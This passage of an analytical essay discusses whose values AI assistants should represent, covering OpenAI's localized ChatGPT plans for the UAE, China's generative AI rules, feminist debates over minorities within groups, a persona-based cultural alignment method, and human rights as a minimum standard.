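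In *Human Rights and Asian Values*, Sen (1997) replied that a single set of values for Asia is implausible because about 60% of humanity lives there, and that even East Asia contains many traditions. Those who call Asian thought authoritarian have also chosen their texts selectively. Confucius advised a follower to tell a prince the truth even if it offended him. The Indian emperors Ashoka and Akbar promoted tolerance, in the third century BCE and the sixteenth century CE respectively. Sen didn't claim that these men were modern liberals, and he included the ancient Indian writer Kautilya, who cared little about ordinary people's liberty. He made the same point about Europe, where Aristotle praised freedom but denied it to women and slaves. Both continents have traditions that support freedom and traditions that oppose it, so a spokesperson for either can cite historical support for either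 position.

Sen also denied that growth in countries such as Singapore proved that authoritarian rule makes people richer. Botswana, a democracy, was growing just as impressively.

The argument about texts doesn't fully answer Lee, whose claim was about what people now expect from their families and governments rather than what Confucius taught. Surveys can test part of that claim, but not whether Lee was entitled to draw political conclusions from it. He had a conflict of interest, because a ruler benefits if people believe their culture values order over opposition. His party won every general election, but it also sued opposition politicians and restricted the press, which made his account harder to contest. Kim Dae-jung, a South Korean dissident whom a military court had once sentenced to death, contested it from outside Singapore in *Is Culture Destiny?* (1994), citing Asian traditions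 in support of democracy. South Koreans elected him president three years later.

### A ChatGPT for the United Arab Emirates

The same dispute may now concern what a chatbot tells people. In May 2025, OpenAI launched OpenAI for Countries, a programme that offered partner governments data centres and a customised ChatGPT for their citizens, "localized in their language and for their culture" (OpenAI, 2025). The company presented the programme as a way to spread "democratic AI" and listed preventing governments from using AI to amass control among its principles, but it didn't limit partnerships to democracies.

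On 6 February 2026, the news site Semafor reported on one such government, the United Arab Emirates (UAE). According to *OpenAI in talks with Abu Dhabi’s G42 to create specialized ChatGPT version* (Albergotti, 2026), OpenAI was working with G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, on a version of ChatGPT for the country. People familiar with the project said it would accommodate the local language, political outlook and limits on speech. OpenAI officials said it was for the government's own use. One person who had worked on it said the UAE hoped the chatbot would follow a political line consistent with the monarchy's. That claim rests on a single unnamed source, and the details were still under discussion.

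The chairman of G42, the company that would help define the local outlook, is Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan. He is the president's brother and the government's national security adviser, and he also runs the country's largest sovereign wealth fund. Citizens have few ways to object. The country bans political parties, and voters selected by the rulers fill only half the seats in an advisory council. Roughly nine in ten residents are foreigners, who cannot vote, so most residents could not choose or remove the people who define the "local outlook".

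OpenAI published its rules for localization on the same day, in *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026). The document doesn't mention the UAE; its example is a ChatGPT for students in Estonia. Under the rules, localization may affect language or tone but can't change the substance or balance of the facts. If the law requires leaving something out, ChatGPT must tell the user in each affected response what type of information is missing and why, though not the information itself. ChatGPT must also identify anything added.

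These rules seem to rule out a royalist chatbot, but they apply only to products that OpenAI offers directly to consumers. The October 2025 version of the Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave, makes the same distinction (OpenAI, 2025). It encourages organisations that run their own ChatGPT subscriptions, and customers who build products on OpenAI's models, to follow the consumer rules, but doesn't require them to.

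| Commitment | ChatGPT for the general public | Products that a government or company runs |
|---|---|---|
| No help with persecution, mass surveillance or manipulation | Required | Required |
| Easy access to safety-critical information | Required | Encouraged |
| Localization leaves the balance of facts alone | Required | Encouraged |
| Users learn what the law has removed | Required | Encouraged |

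A version for Emirati officials probably belongs in the last column. If so, OpenAI could keep its promises and still supply a chatbot that expresses the monarchy's political views, unless doing so amounted to manipulation or eroded civic participation, which the company forbids everywhere. The two accounts of 6 February are therefore compatible. Albergotti also reports that the global ChatGPT would remain available in the UAE, with notices where Emirati law forbids content, so officials could compare the two versions.

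On 29 October 2026, OpenAI reorganised the Model Spec around five values. Mowshowitz (2026) compared the old and new texts in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found the "red-line principles" unchanged. These principles include the consumer commitments, which therefore appear to have survived, along with their limits. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), the model should still approach questions objectively by default, but users and developers can explicitly ask for a particular perspective. The model shouldn't guess that someone wants one. A ministry that builds a product would be its developer, so it could ask for its own perspective. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, reports that the new text also tells the model to follow social norms. In a country that is split 70% to 30%, someone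 must still decide whose norms count.

Four days later, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, signed four agreements in Abu Dhabi while the crown prince looked on. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI Abu Dhabi deals put AI to work on permits and investments*, describes three of them:

- The government is using OpenAI's models to check applications for permits and certificates against its regulations, starting with food imports. Officials make the final decisions and can trace each assessment to a rule.
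- Mubadala, a state investor, will use AI to find and assess investments.
- Inception42, a subsidiary of G42, will spend five years bringing OpenAI's models to the country's government, businesses and schools.

The other agreement is with the state oil company, according to Al-Monitor's *OpenAI's Altman signs UAE energy, government deals amid Gulf funding push* (2026). A senior official told Essaid (2026), in *OpenAI deal to cut Abu Dhabi government processing times*, that the partnership began early in the year, when Semafor reported on the localized ChatGPT. It is unclear whether that version was finished, dropped or made part of the five-year agreement.

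The question of who speaks for a culture matters more in schools than for a permit checker, which applies published rules and has little need for a political outlook. If Inception42 runs the product that pupils use, OpenAI's rule about the balance of facts may be only a recommendation. A 15-year-old also can't easily switch to another history teacher. OpenAI has less reason to press a partner that could help fund it. A G42-backed investment firm bought OpenAI shares in October 2025, and Al-Monitor reports that OpenAI was seeking more money from Middle Eastern investors when it signed the November agreements.

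### China's published rule

China's government sets the values of chatbots by regulation rather than private agreement. Its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services took effect on 15 August 2023. Article 4 requires anyone who provides or uses such services to "uphold core socialist values". The same clause forbids content that incites people to overthrow the socialist system, harms the country's image or undermines national unity, along with terrorism, ethnic hatred, violence, obscenity and false information. (The phrase that Gardels quoted, "embody core socialist values", matches an earlier draft, which applied it to the generated content.) The measures cover services offered to the public in mainland China and exempt companies that develop AI without offering it to that public.

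In 2012 the Chinese Communist Party announced 12 core socialist values: prosperity, democracy, civility, harmony, freedom, equality, justice, the rule of law, patriotism, dedication, integrity and friendliness. Few people would reject the list, and most Chinese people may well endorse it. The party exercises its authority by deciding what "democracy" or "harmony" means in a particular answer.

Officials have turned the rule into a test. In a technical document from February 2024, they told companies to keep a bank of at least 2,000 questions covering 31 risks, the first of which is violating core socialist values. Testers draw at least 1,000 questions from the bank, and 90% of the model's answers must be acceptable. To check that the model doesn't simply refuse to answer, testers also use a separate set of questions, some about China's political system and history, and the model may decline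 no more than 5% of them. The procedure resembles the tests of cultural alignment described earlier, except that testers judge answers by what the state considers acceptable instead of by survey data. High scores would therefore show compliance with the government, but not what people in China believe.

Anyone can read China's rule, which is an advantage over the arrangement Albergotti describes. A user who gets an evasive answer about a protest can at least find out which law the company was obeying. But people in China can't vote out the officials who wrote the rule, and a public campaign against it could itself count as undermining social stability.

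### If no local authority decides

A government could fairly reply that somebody has to set an assistant's values, and if nobody in the country does it, a foreign company will. For example, Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* calls itself the final authority on the company's vision for its Claude models. It credits people at Anthropic and elsewhere, as well as several Claude models, as contributors, and nobody in Country A elected them. OpenAI's Model Spec also comes from inside the company. OpenAI collects views from around the world and, as Constantin reports, has asked the public where they disagree with the new version, but it doesn't have to act on the replies. The company isn't independent of every government either, since OpenAI for Countries promises to work "in coordination with the US government", and people in the UAE or Country A have no vote in American elections.

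This reply is strongest for elected governments. Voters in Country A can remove a minister who gives bad instructions to AI companies, a court can strike the instructions down, and journalists can publish them. A company's users can stop using its product, but they have no comparable checks on the company. National self-determination is also a reason to prefer a country's own institutions to a foreign developer. A developer that ignored a law passed by Country A's parliament on the grounds that its own staff had better values would be repeating a colonial habit.

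But an election gives a government authority to make rules, not expertise in what people believe. Country A's parliament could require AI assistants to mention a public mediation service in family disputes. Opponents could campaign to repeal the law and remain full members of the nation. If the culture minister instead declares that the people of Country A believe in obedience, opponents can't repeal the declaration, which also implies that the 30% who disagree are less authentic citizens. A developer can obey the law without training its assistant to repeat the declaration.

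The reply is much weaker for governments that nobody can vote out. They can still require a company to obey the law as a condition of operating in the country, but that only reflects their power, and the company shouldn't describe the result as cultural representation. This doesn't mean the company must decide by itself what represents the culture. Citizens' panels, community groups and competing products can each limit its discretion, and an assistant that explains the range of local views leaves less for anyone to decide on other people's behalf.

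Whoever sets the values, dissenters need to know about it before they can object. In Country A, the developer could publish the ministry's instructions, name the people it consulted, record their disagreements and set a date for review. It could also accept complaints from people who aren't official members of anything. The woman would then be able to learn that "our culture expects you to obey" came from a ministry circular, and that a women's group had objected to it. (Whether she also needs protection from the ministry is a separate question.)

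## Protecting women, minorities and dissenters inside the group

If the developer published the ministry's instructions, the woman in Country A could object to them, but her parents and her employer might find out that she had. Many people who disagree with their group keep quiet for such reasons. Since the 1990s, political theorists have debated what a state owes these people when it gives their group special treatment. Most of the arguments also apply to an AI system that adapts to a group's values.

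### Minorities within minorities

The debate grew out of multiculturalism, the view that states should help minority groups keep their distinct ways of life rather than expect them to blend in. A state might let religious courts decide divorces, for example. In "Internal Minorities and Their Rights" (1994), the philosopher Leslie Green pointed out that these groups contain minorities of their own. Internal minorities are people who are outnumbered or lack power within a group that the state accommodates. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiculturalism* (2010) lists religious dissenters, sexual minorities, women and children as examples.

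Green's main argument is that if a majority's power over a minority is a reason to protect the minority, then the minority's power over its own members is a reason to protect them too. Green warned that a society could become "a mosaic of tyrannies" if it did not protect those members.

Country A is a sovereign state, but it is the weaker party when it deals with a foreign AI company, and it asks the company for accommodation much as a minority asks a state. If the company agrees to follow the 70% who favour obedience, the other 30% become an internal minority.

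Kymlicka tried to separate good accommodations from bad ones. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he defends "external protections", which a group claims against outsiders to make itself less vulnerable to their economic and political power, but rejects "internal restrictions", which a group claims against its own members. Country A is seeking an external protection if it asks for answers as accurate as those English speakers get, or asks the assistant not to treat every arranged marriage as abuse. Asking the assistant to tell daughters to obey, or to leave out the law that lets them marry without their family's consent, would be seeking an internal restriction.

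Feminist critics reply that the same right can protect a group from outsiders and leave its members without outside help against the group. The Santa Clara Pueblo, a Native American people in New Mexico, counted the children of men who married outsiders as members, but not the children of women who did. In 1978 the US Supreme Court refused to let a woman challenge the rule in federal court, out of respect for the Pueblo's self-government, which left her with no outside court to appeal to.

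The legal scholar Ayelet Shachar studied such cases in *Multicultural Jurisdictions* (2001). She says that accommodations meant to reduce inequality between groups "may end up reinforcing power hierarchies within them" (quoted in Phillips, *Multiculturalism without Culture*, 2007). The members most at risk then bear a disproportionate share of the burden. Shachar's remedy is to divide authority so that neither the state nor the group holds all of it. A religious body might decide whether a wedding was valid while the state divided the couple's property, and a member could turn to one if the other failed them. A developer could similarly let clerics in Country A supply the assistant's account of the ceremony without giving them any influence over what it says about the woman's legal rights.

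### Okin's case against group rights

The political philosopher Susan Moller Okin (1997), in *Is Multiculturalism Bad for Women?*, made the conflict famous. A fuller version of the argument followed in *Feminism and Multiculturalism* (Okin, 1998). In outline, it has six steps:

1. Women should have the same dignity as men and the same chance to live fulfilling, freely chosen lives.
2. Most cultures are much concerned with sex, marriage and family life, and one of their main aims is to help men control women.
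3. Many of the minorities that claim group rights are more patriarchal than the society around them.
4. Girls learn their roles mainly at home, where a check for formal discrimination won't find the problem.
5. Group rights strengthen the people who already have power in the group, usually its older men.
6. Women therefore don't clearly gain from their group's preservation, and nobody should grant it special rights without consulting them, especially the young ones.

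For the second step, Okin relied partly on Sebastian Poulter's study of legal claims made by immigrant groups and Gypsies in Britain. A few concerned matters such as motorcycle helmets for Sikhs, but the great majority concerned sex inequality, including child marriage, forced marriage and unfair divorce. Almost all the court cases arose because women or girls said that their own group was violating their rights. The cases are good evidence of where culture and individual rights conflict, but weak evidence of how most families in those groups live, because women and girls who are content with how they are treated don't go to court.

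Okin found Kymlicka's distinction too weak because a group can have no formal rule against women and still raise its daughters to give way. An AI system could unintentionally have a similar effect. If the developer trains the assistant on Country A's average values, it will tell daughters to obey even though nobody there asked for an internal restriction.

The fifth step applies wherever a few people define the group's values for everyone else, as the ministry did, however patriarchal the culture is. It also covers people other than women. Halley, in *Culture Constrains*, agrees that conflicts over women's rights are prominent in these debates but is puzzled that people so often treat them as the whole problem. In Country A, a young man whose parents have picked a bride for him faces the same pressure to obey and may have more trouble than his sister finding a support group.

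### Women as victims of their culture

Okin wrote in her essay that women in a strongly patriarchal minority might be much better off if their culture became extinct or, preferably, changed to treat them as equals. This sentence particularly angered critics, who took it as contempt for the cultures and the women in them.

Several of Okin's critics objected that she portrayed women as victims who don't think for themselves. Azizah al-Hibri, a scholar of Islamic law, complained that Okin confused Islam with the customs of particular societies and overlooked Muslim women who argue for equality from within their religion. The political theorist Bonnie Honig pointed out that a practice such as veiling can have several meanings, and that some women use it to move more freely in public and at work. In *A Varied Moral World*, Parekh describes Muslim girls in France and the Netherlands who chose to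 wear headscarves, partly to reassure conservative parents and partly to show white boys at school how they wished to be treated.

Other critics objected to the comparison with the West. Bhabha, in *Liberalism's Sacred Cow*, notes how much violence women in liberal societies suffer at home. In *Feminism versus Multiculturalism*, the legal scholar Leti Volpp discusses the idea that minority cultures oppress women more than Western ones do. She traces it partly to the history of colonialism and argues that it draws attention away from other forces that affect women's lives. A nurse in Country A may depend on her parents because her wages are too low to rent a room, and the assistant would misunderstand her situation if it attributed her dependence entirely to culture.

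In *Susan Okin Responds*, Okin denied wanting to eliminate any culture and said she opposed special rights meant to keep a culture going. She said she emphasized young women because they usually have the most at stake, and they often disagree with one another. She added that older women may resist change because their standing partly depends on having raised their children to fit the prescribed roles.

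The charge of cultural imperialism is weaker than it sounds, because many non-Western women make the same criticisms of their own traditions. Kukathas (2001) points this out in *Is feminism bad for multiculturalism?*, even though he rejects Okin's conclusion. Honig and Parekh are right that women use tradition for their own purposes, but this doesn't refute the argument about power. A daughter may be skilled at working within her family's customs and still lose a dispute if only her elders can say what those customs are.

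A developer could make either side's mistake. An assistant built to treat women as victims might answer a woman's question about marriage with a shelter's phone number, even if her parents merely dislike her fiancé's job. One built to accept the group's official account would tell her to obey her parents.

Condemning the culture can also backfire. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the political theorist Cécile Laborde argues that France's ban on headscarves in state schools encouraged parents to move their daughters to religious schools, where they would meet fewer points of view. If an assistant lectured parents about patriarchy, they might similarly remove it from their daughters' phones.

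### Accommodation without group authority

Phillips thinks that Okin's main claims should be uncontroversial among feminists, but she wants to keep multiculturalism. She proposes that we stop treating culture as something that makes people act as they do. In her view, culture influences people, as class and gender do, but they still make their own decisions. For example, some European governments tried to prevent forced marriages by banning marriages with partners from overseas for anyone under a certain age, such as 21 or 24. Phillips objects that this policy treats all parents in the affected groups as coercive and all their daughters as submissive.

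Phillips doesn't conclude that governments should ignore cultural groups. Rules that suit the majority can be unfair to everyone else. British law, for instance, lets Sikhs wear turbans instead of helmets on motorcycles. Few Sikhs seem to use this exemption, and it gives nobody power over Sikhs who prefer a helmet.

Accommodations of this kind suit an AI system well. The woman in Country A could ask for advice that fits her religion, and the assistant could give it without first deciding what all believers must think. A friend who has left the faith could ask for different advice, and neither of them would need permission from a cleric or a ministry.

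### The freedom to leave

Kukathas agrees with Okin that feminism and multiculturalism conflict, but would give priority to multiculturalism. He rejects group rights, so he wouldn't offer the elders any subsidy or legal power. He thinks the state should leave communities alone, even illiberal ones, because individuals are free to form associations and to leave them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he accepts that this means tolerating some communities that enforce arranged marriages or leave children unschooled.

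The obvious difficulty is that leaving can be very hard. Okin describes how Ultra-Orthodox Jewish boys in Israel learned little secular material beyond some elementary arithmetic, which prepared them badly for any life except religious study. Girls had a broader education, but it trained them to support their husbands' study and raise many children. Okin used the example against two other defenders of group rights, but it also applies to Kukathas, since children can't easily leave a community that has taught them little they could use elsewhere.

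Even a well-educated adult may have too much to lose by leaving a religion or culture. Green argued that leaving is so painful that we can't assume people who stay do so willingly. Phillips thinks a right to leave protects people too little, partly because relying on it means underrating how much belonging matters to them. For example, a nurse in the capital may be able to afford a room of her own but be unable to bear losing her mother and sisters.

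Okin also uses one of Kukathas's own arguments against him. He opposes group rights partly because a group's elite and its ordinary members can have different interests. But he judges a way of life by whether the people in it acquiesce, and outsiders usually learn from the elite whether they do.

The woman can switch assistants by opening a different app, which is much easier than leaving her family. But switching would help her little if every good model in her language followed the same national average. An assistant can also make it easier or harder for her to leave home, since it can explain the law, help her work out a budget and tell her that three in ten adults share her view. Kukathas's position depends on people being able to leave, so even he has a reason to object to an assistant that hides this information.

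### How often dissenters hear their own view

If an AI targets the average view in Country A, 70% of adults always hear their own view when they ask about obedience, and the other 30% never do.

Under a distribution target, a dissenter hears her own view 30% of the time, and someone in the majority hears his 70% of the time. For a random adult, the chance of hearing their own view is

0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58

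This is lower than the 0.70 under an average target, so a distribution target helps dissenters but lowers the overall match. A distribution target also rewards people who ask repeatedly. If the woman asks in three separate conversations, she has a 66% chance (1 − 0.7³) of being told at least once that she may choose. If her father does the same, he has a 97% chance (1 − 0.3³) of being told at least once that she should obey. Each could then show the other the answer they preferred.

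People in the majority on one question may also be in the minority on others. If opinion splits 70% to 30% on each of ten questions, and people's answers to them are independent, only 2.8% of people (0.7¹⁰) side with the majority on all ten. The average person dissents on three. An assistant that always gave the majority's answer would then express a set of opinions that hardly anyone in Country A holds.

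Real opinions tend to go together, because someone who rejects obedience to parents may also reject other traditional rules. The more closely they go together, the more people the "typical" citizen represents, and the more completely an assistant that answers like that citizen shuts out everyone else. If exactly the same people dissented on all ten questions, the assistant would agree with 70% of people every time, and the other 30% would never hear their own view on any of the ten.

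Two studies already discussed suggest who may lose out in practice. The models in Pothugunta and Lalor's study overstated agreement about religion, which hides believers who have doubts. In Wightman and colleagues' European data, the models' default answers were a relatively poor match for the views of Muslims and of people who struggled on their income. A national target wouldn't necessarily close those gaps, since everyone in the country would still get the same answers, which would be closest to the views of the largest groups.

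### A panel of four personas

Dao-Sy, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Training-Free Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models via Persona Disagreement*, tried to take disagreement within a country into account. Their method, called DISCA, leaves the model's parameters unchanged and adjusts its answers as it gives them. They tested it mainly on the Moral Machine's dilemmas about self-driving cars. It works roughly as follows:

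1. World Values Survey averages supply four short descriptions, or personas, for each country. Three are adults of different ages (under 36, 36 to 55, and over 55), and the fourth represents the whole population.
2. The model answers each dilemma as each of the four, and once more with no description. The researchers record how strongly it leans towards one option each time.
3. The program averages the four personas' leanings.
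4. It then looks for a small change to the average that would suit the personas better. A loss to one persona counts for more than an equal gain to another. The program searches twice and shrinks the change if the two searches disagree.
5. Once it has handled 50 dilemmas for a country, it also pulls each new answer towards the average of its earlier ones.

The researchers compared the results with people's decisions in 20 countries. On six of the seven models, DISCA reduced the distance between the model's preferences and the country's by 10% to 24%, and on the smallest by 3%. Most of the improvement came from the personas and the last step.

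The search in step 4 is meant to protect a persona who strongly objects. Removing it slightly improved the average match between the model and each country's overall preferences on all seven models. But this test doesn't measure whether a minority is spared, so the result doesn't show that the protection is worthless.

Dao-Sy and colleagues also checked how often the adjustment moved answers away from a persona's leaning. In their internal scoring, a persona's score is negative if the adjustment leaves the answer further from that persona's leaning than it was before. With two sizes of the Qwen2.5 model, at least one of the four personas had a negative score in 51.4% and 53.3% of the dilemmas. The researchers warn that this isn't a rate of harm to real people, because the personas are only descriptions. Some losses are also unavoidable. If three personas lean towards an option by 1, the fourth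 leans against it by 1 and the unadjusted model is neutral, then moving to the average of 0.5 brings the answer closer to three of them and further from the fourth.

The panel also leaves out most internal minorities. Three of its members differ by age, and the fourth is the national average again. None represents women, a religious minority or speakers of a minority language. The four American personas have the same descriptions on eight of ten values and differ only in national pride and in how strictly they judge contested moral issues.

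Such a panel can miss a large minority in Country A. If 30% of every age group there rejects obedience, all four personas will probably favour it, and the panel will look unanimous. Dao-Sy and colleagues suggest using regional or community surveys to build other panels, which would help where those surveys exist and reach enough people.

Under the heading "Alignment is not legitimacy", their paper says that a close match with a population doesn't show that the majority's preference ought to govern a decision. They also say that nobody should use DISCA to make decisions about individuals in religious or family matters, and that a system should never infer a person's values from their nationality. Where users have stated their own preferences, those should come first. By these rules, DISCA shouldn't decide what to tell the woman about her marriage.

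### One answer for each member

Much of the dispute between Okin, Kymlicka and Kukathas exists because the law usually has to set one rule for everyone. A court either recognises the elders' authority over a marriage or it doesn't, and the Pueblo can't have a different membership rule for each family. But an assistant can answer each member separately. It can help the daughter plan a conversation with her father, and help her father understand her reasons, without deciding which of them speaks for Country A.

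This makes Kymlicka's distinction easier to apply. The developer can give the whole country better service in its own language, which is an external protection, and still let every user ask for advice that differs from the majority's. A father who wants to know what his religion expects of parents loses nothing when his daughter gets a different kind of answer.

Separate answers don't remove every conflict. If the father asks how to frighten his daughter into giving in, the assistant can't serve them both. Whether it should refuse depends on minimum standards, which are rules that local values may not override. Some uses also need a single answer. If Country A's courts use an AI system to suggest terms in family mediation, the daughter and her father will receive the same proposal, and Okin's questions about who shaped it apply again.

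It also matters who controls the settings. Leibo and colleagues would let communities, including religious ones, customise their own assistants. If a congregation provides the assistant and only its leaders can change how it treats marriage, those leaders regain the authority that Phillips wanted to take away. Adult members should at least be able to see the instructions and switch them off. A 15-year-old is a harder case, because parents have a legitimate say in what their children use, and the child may have no other source of advice.

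Private answers can also keep dissenters isolated. Norms often change when people who disagree with them discover how many others do too. If each of the 30% gets sympathetic advice alone on a phone, they may never find one another, and the next generation of daughters will face the same expectation. The assistant could therefore tell the woman how common her view is and, if she wants, how to reach the women's group that objected to the ministry's instructions. Before putting this in writing, it should ask whether anyone else reads her messages.

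## Deciding when a group's values should not be followed

Suppose the developer has heard out every dissenter in Country A, and most people there still believe that adult children should obey their parents about marriage. The majority may simply be wrong. The objection that representation isn't moral correctness has three steps:

1. The members of a group can be mistaken about what is right, even if nearly all of them agree.
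2. A model that matches the group perfectly will repeat the mistake.
3. So matching a group isn't enough to give a model good values.

The argument depends on the first step, which most people accept once they look at particular survey answers. *Should LLMs be WEIRD?* (Zhou, Constantinides and Quercia, 2025) reports that 91% of New Zealanders told the World Values Survey it is never justified for a man to beat his wife, but only 23% of people in Tajikistan did. The other 77% includes anyone who chose 2 on the ten-point scale, so many of them may have come close to saying "never". Even so, a model that matched the distribution of Tajikistan's answers would tell roughly three in four women who asked that a beating could sometimes be justified.

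Zhou and colleagues also asked five older models the survey's questions. Three of these models (GPT-4, Qwen and BLOOM) then judged by majority vote whether the answers, including their own, violated the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. The violation rate ranged from 11.9% for GPT-4 to 15.6% for BLOOM, one of the two models whose answers were least Western. Zhou and colleagues conclude that discriminatory answers become more likely as cultural representation increases, but the evidence for this is weak. Qwen, the other of the two least Western models, had almost the same rate as GPT-3.5, the most Western one (14.0% and 13.9%). The judges also counted as a violation a model's answer that elections often exclude opposition candidates, although that answer describes a wrong without approving of it. The human survey answers support the objection better than the comparison between models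 does.

### The reformer's problem

Moral relativists reject the first step because they think right and wrong depend on the culture, so nothing outside a culture could show its values to be mistaken. *Meta-ethics and AI* (2026) traces the view to the generous thought that we shouldn't fault people who judge differently from us, because we would probably agree with them if we had grown up where they did. That is a good reason not to blame them, but it doesn't make them right, since someone raised to believe that the sun circles the earth would probably believe it and still be wrong.

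Relativism also makes reformers wrong by definition. An abolitionist in a slaveholding society would be mistaken until enough people agreed with her. The American South is a less clear example than it seems, because enslaved people made up 57% of South Carolina's population in 1860. A survey that included them might well have found a majority against slavery, so the fault would lie in leaving them out.

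The Quakers of colonial Pennsylvania are a harder case. Many of their leaders owned slaves, and enslaved people were a small minority of the colony. Benjamin Lay, a Quaker who had seen slavery in Barbados, published a book in 1737 that called slaveholders apostates, and the Quakers expelled him the next year. Their yearly meeting began to discipline members who bought or sold slaves in 1758, and it forbade members to own them in 1776, 17 years after Lay's death. If the group's prevailing view decided what was right, Lay's claim that slavery was wrong was false in 1737 and became true after he died, even though slavery was no crueller in 1776.

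A relativist can reply that Lay was right all along by the Quakers' own deeper values, because he appealed to beliefs they already held, such as the equality of all people before God. This is a good reply, but a developer can't use it to defend using survey results as the target for an AI's values. If a culture's real values include conclusions that most of its members haven't yet drawn, an opinion poll is a poor record of those values.

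Leibo and colleagues describe reform differently. They borrow the philosopher Richard Rorty's picture of moral progress as sewing a large, many-coloured quilt, rather than getting a clearer view of some deep truth. On this account, Lay helped to persuade people to live differently, but he didn't discover anything. But anyone who calls this change progress must still judge that the later Quakers had better values than the earlier ones.

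### Fair procedures and majority opinion

Most people who want representative AI aren't relativists. They can accept that a group may be wrong and still argue that people who disagree need a fair way to decide. Voters who lose an election seldom conclude that the majority was right, but they accept the result because they don't trust anyone to overrule it and may win next time. A developer that follows Country A's majority could likewise say that it is declining to put its own opinion above everyone else's, without claiming that obedience is correct.

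This is a good defence of shared rules that people have had a chance to debate and vote on. It is a weaker defence of shared rules for advice, since advice can differ from one person to the next. There are also limits on what a fair procedure may decide. Even if every adult in Country A voted on whether this woman should marry her fiancé, and officials counted the votes honestly, she would have good reason to say that the decision was not theirs to make.

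Some defenders might go further and treat majority opinion as evidence of what is right. They could cite a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet proved in 1785. It implies that if each of 1,200 people independently has a 55% chance of judging a question correctly, the majority is almost certain to be right, but if each has a 45% chance, the majority is almost certain to be wrong. People who learned their values from the same schools and relatives also don't judge independently. And in Country B 70% reject obedience, so unless relativism is true, the theorem's assumptions must fail in at least one of the two countries, and we can't tell which from the surveys.

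### Varshney's charge of moral absolutism

A developer who sets the majority's view aside has to act on some other view, probably its own. *Decolonial AI Alignment* (Varshney, 2024) calls it moral absolutism when a powerful company treats its own, usually Western, ethics as correct for everyone. Varshney argues that AI companies now displace local moral traditions much as colonial rulers did. The companies tell models to be helpful and harmless, which sounds impossible to oppose, but don't ask who should be helped or protected from harm. They keep the models closed, so communities can't retrain them, and their contractors may withhold pay from raters who don't apply the company's values.

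Varshney's alternative draws on Hindu moral philosophy, especially *viśeṣa-dharma*, the idea that right conduct depends on a person's situation and relationships. Communities would create small sets of extra parameters that adjust an open model to their values. Varshney imagines a public library of these sets and a controller that selects among them based on context.

The charge is strongest as a complaint about power. If one company has too much influence over people's values, it should open its models and share its decisions, but its influence is no reason to think that wife-beating is acceptable anywhere. If the company adopts the local majority's view instead, it still imposes that view on the other 30%. Laukkonen and colleagues argue more generally that when values are fundamentally opposed, any design of an AI system involves a moral choice.

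Varshney's framework is only partly relativist. Alongside *viśeṣa-dharma*, it includes *sādhāraṇa-dharma*, common duties such as telling the truth and not harming living beings, though a soldier may kill in battle and a doctor may lie to spare a patient from shock. Varshney also acknowledges critics who point to caste oppression and patriarchal texts, and replies that people can separate caste and gender from Hinduism and recover a compassionate tradition. In other words, some parts of a tradition deserve to survive and others don't, which is also the objection to pure representation.

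Varshney responds to the worry that such a system might have no notion of right and wrong by saying that dismantling paternalistic arguments like this is part of decolonisation. This calls the worry paternalistic but doesn't answer it. Varshney's proposal later includes a better answer, in which communities that are unsure of their values argue about them and revise them until they fit together. Lay would have recognised this process, which is very different from copying survey answers.

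A sceptic may say that nobody knows which values are correct, so a developer shouldn't correct anyone's. But this doubt applies equally to the majority's values. People are also more sure of some judgements than others. A developer can be confident that nobody should force a woman into marriage, and act on that. If it is quite unsure how much a grown daughter owes her parents, it can leave that for her to decide.

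### What four compromises would have the assistant say

Several compromises respect local values within limits. For each one, the table shows what the assistant would tell the woman in Country A and how it would respond if her father asked how to frighten her into giving in. In this example, the law lets adults marry without their parents' consent.

| Compromise | To the woman | To her father |
|---|---|---|
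| Follow local values above a minimum set by human rights | Nobody may force her to marry or stop her from marrying, but a good daughter would normally follow her parents' wishes | Refuses, and offers to help him explain his objections |
| Adapt manners and examples, but not facts or rights | She has the right to marry him, and an uncle might be the best person to break the news | Refuses as it would anywhere, in suitably respectful language |
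| Describe local views without endorsing them | Seven in ten adults would say she should obey, and three in ten that the choice is hers | Some parents make threats, and others think it shameful |
| Separate questions with a settled answer from those with several | She is free to decide, and people disagree about how much weight her parents' wishes deserve | Refuses to help with threats, but sets out different views on how far parents may go in persuading her |

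### Human rights as a minimum

*Normative Moral Pluralism for AI* (2025) proposes a general version of the first compromise, in which a system may adopt local norms if they are compatible with a "universal threshold". Such minimum standards usually come from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. Article 16 gives adults the right to marry and requires the free and full consent of both spouses. This tells the woman that she may marry, but it doesn't help her decide whether marrying would be wise.

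Critics reply that the Universal Declaration of Human Rights is itself culturally biased. Varshney objects to its use in Anthropic's instructions for Claude, arguing that it assumes a universal morality and is "subject to coloniality". The executive board of the American Anthropological Association raised a similar worry in 1947, when it asked how the declaration, then still a draft, could avoid being a statement of Western values. Much of Africa and Asia was under colonial rule and had no vote on the declaration.

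The drafting history is a partial reply to this criticism. Peng Chun Chang of China and Charles Malik of Lebanon were among the main drafters, and Hansa Mehta of India got "all men" changed to "all human beings". Saudi Arabia's delegate complained that the article on marriage followed Western standards, but Shaista Ikramullah of Pakistan defended it as a way to combat child and forced marriage. The dispute over marriage was therefore among Muslim delegates as well as between Islam and the West. In the final vote, 48 countries were in favour, none were against, and eight, including Saudi Arabia, abstained.

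These delegates were mostly highly educated government appointees, so they are open to the same doubts as anyone else who speaks for a culture. Later agreements partly make up for the missing countries. The African Charter of 1981 includes a duty to respect one's parents at all times. In 2003 African governments added a protocol on women's rights that forbids any marriage without the free and full consent of both parties. An assistant could honour both documents by helping the woman to disagree with her parents respectfully.

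People who agree on a text can still interpret it differently. In *UDHRBench*, Raad, Morssy and colleagues (2026) put 1,124 questions about the declaration to four models. Two of the researchers judged that 11.2% of ChatGPT's answers conflicted with the declaration, compared with 35.8% of Gemini's and 42.1% of Grok's. The questions were deliberately difficult, so these rates don't describe ordinary use.

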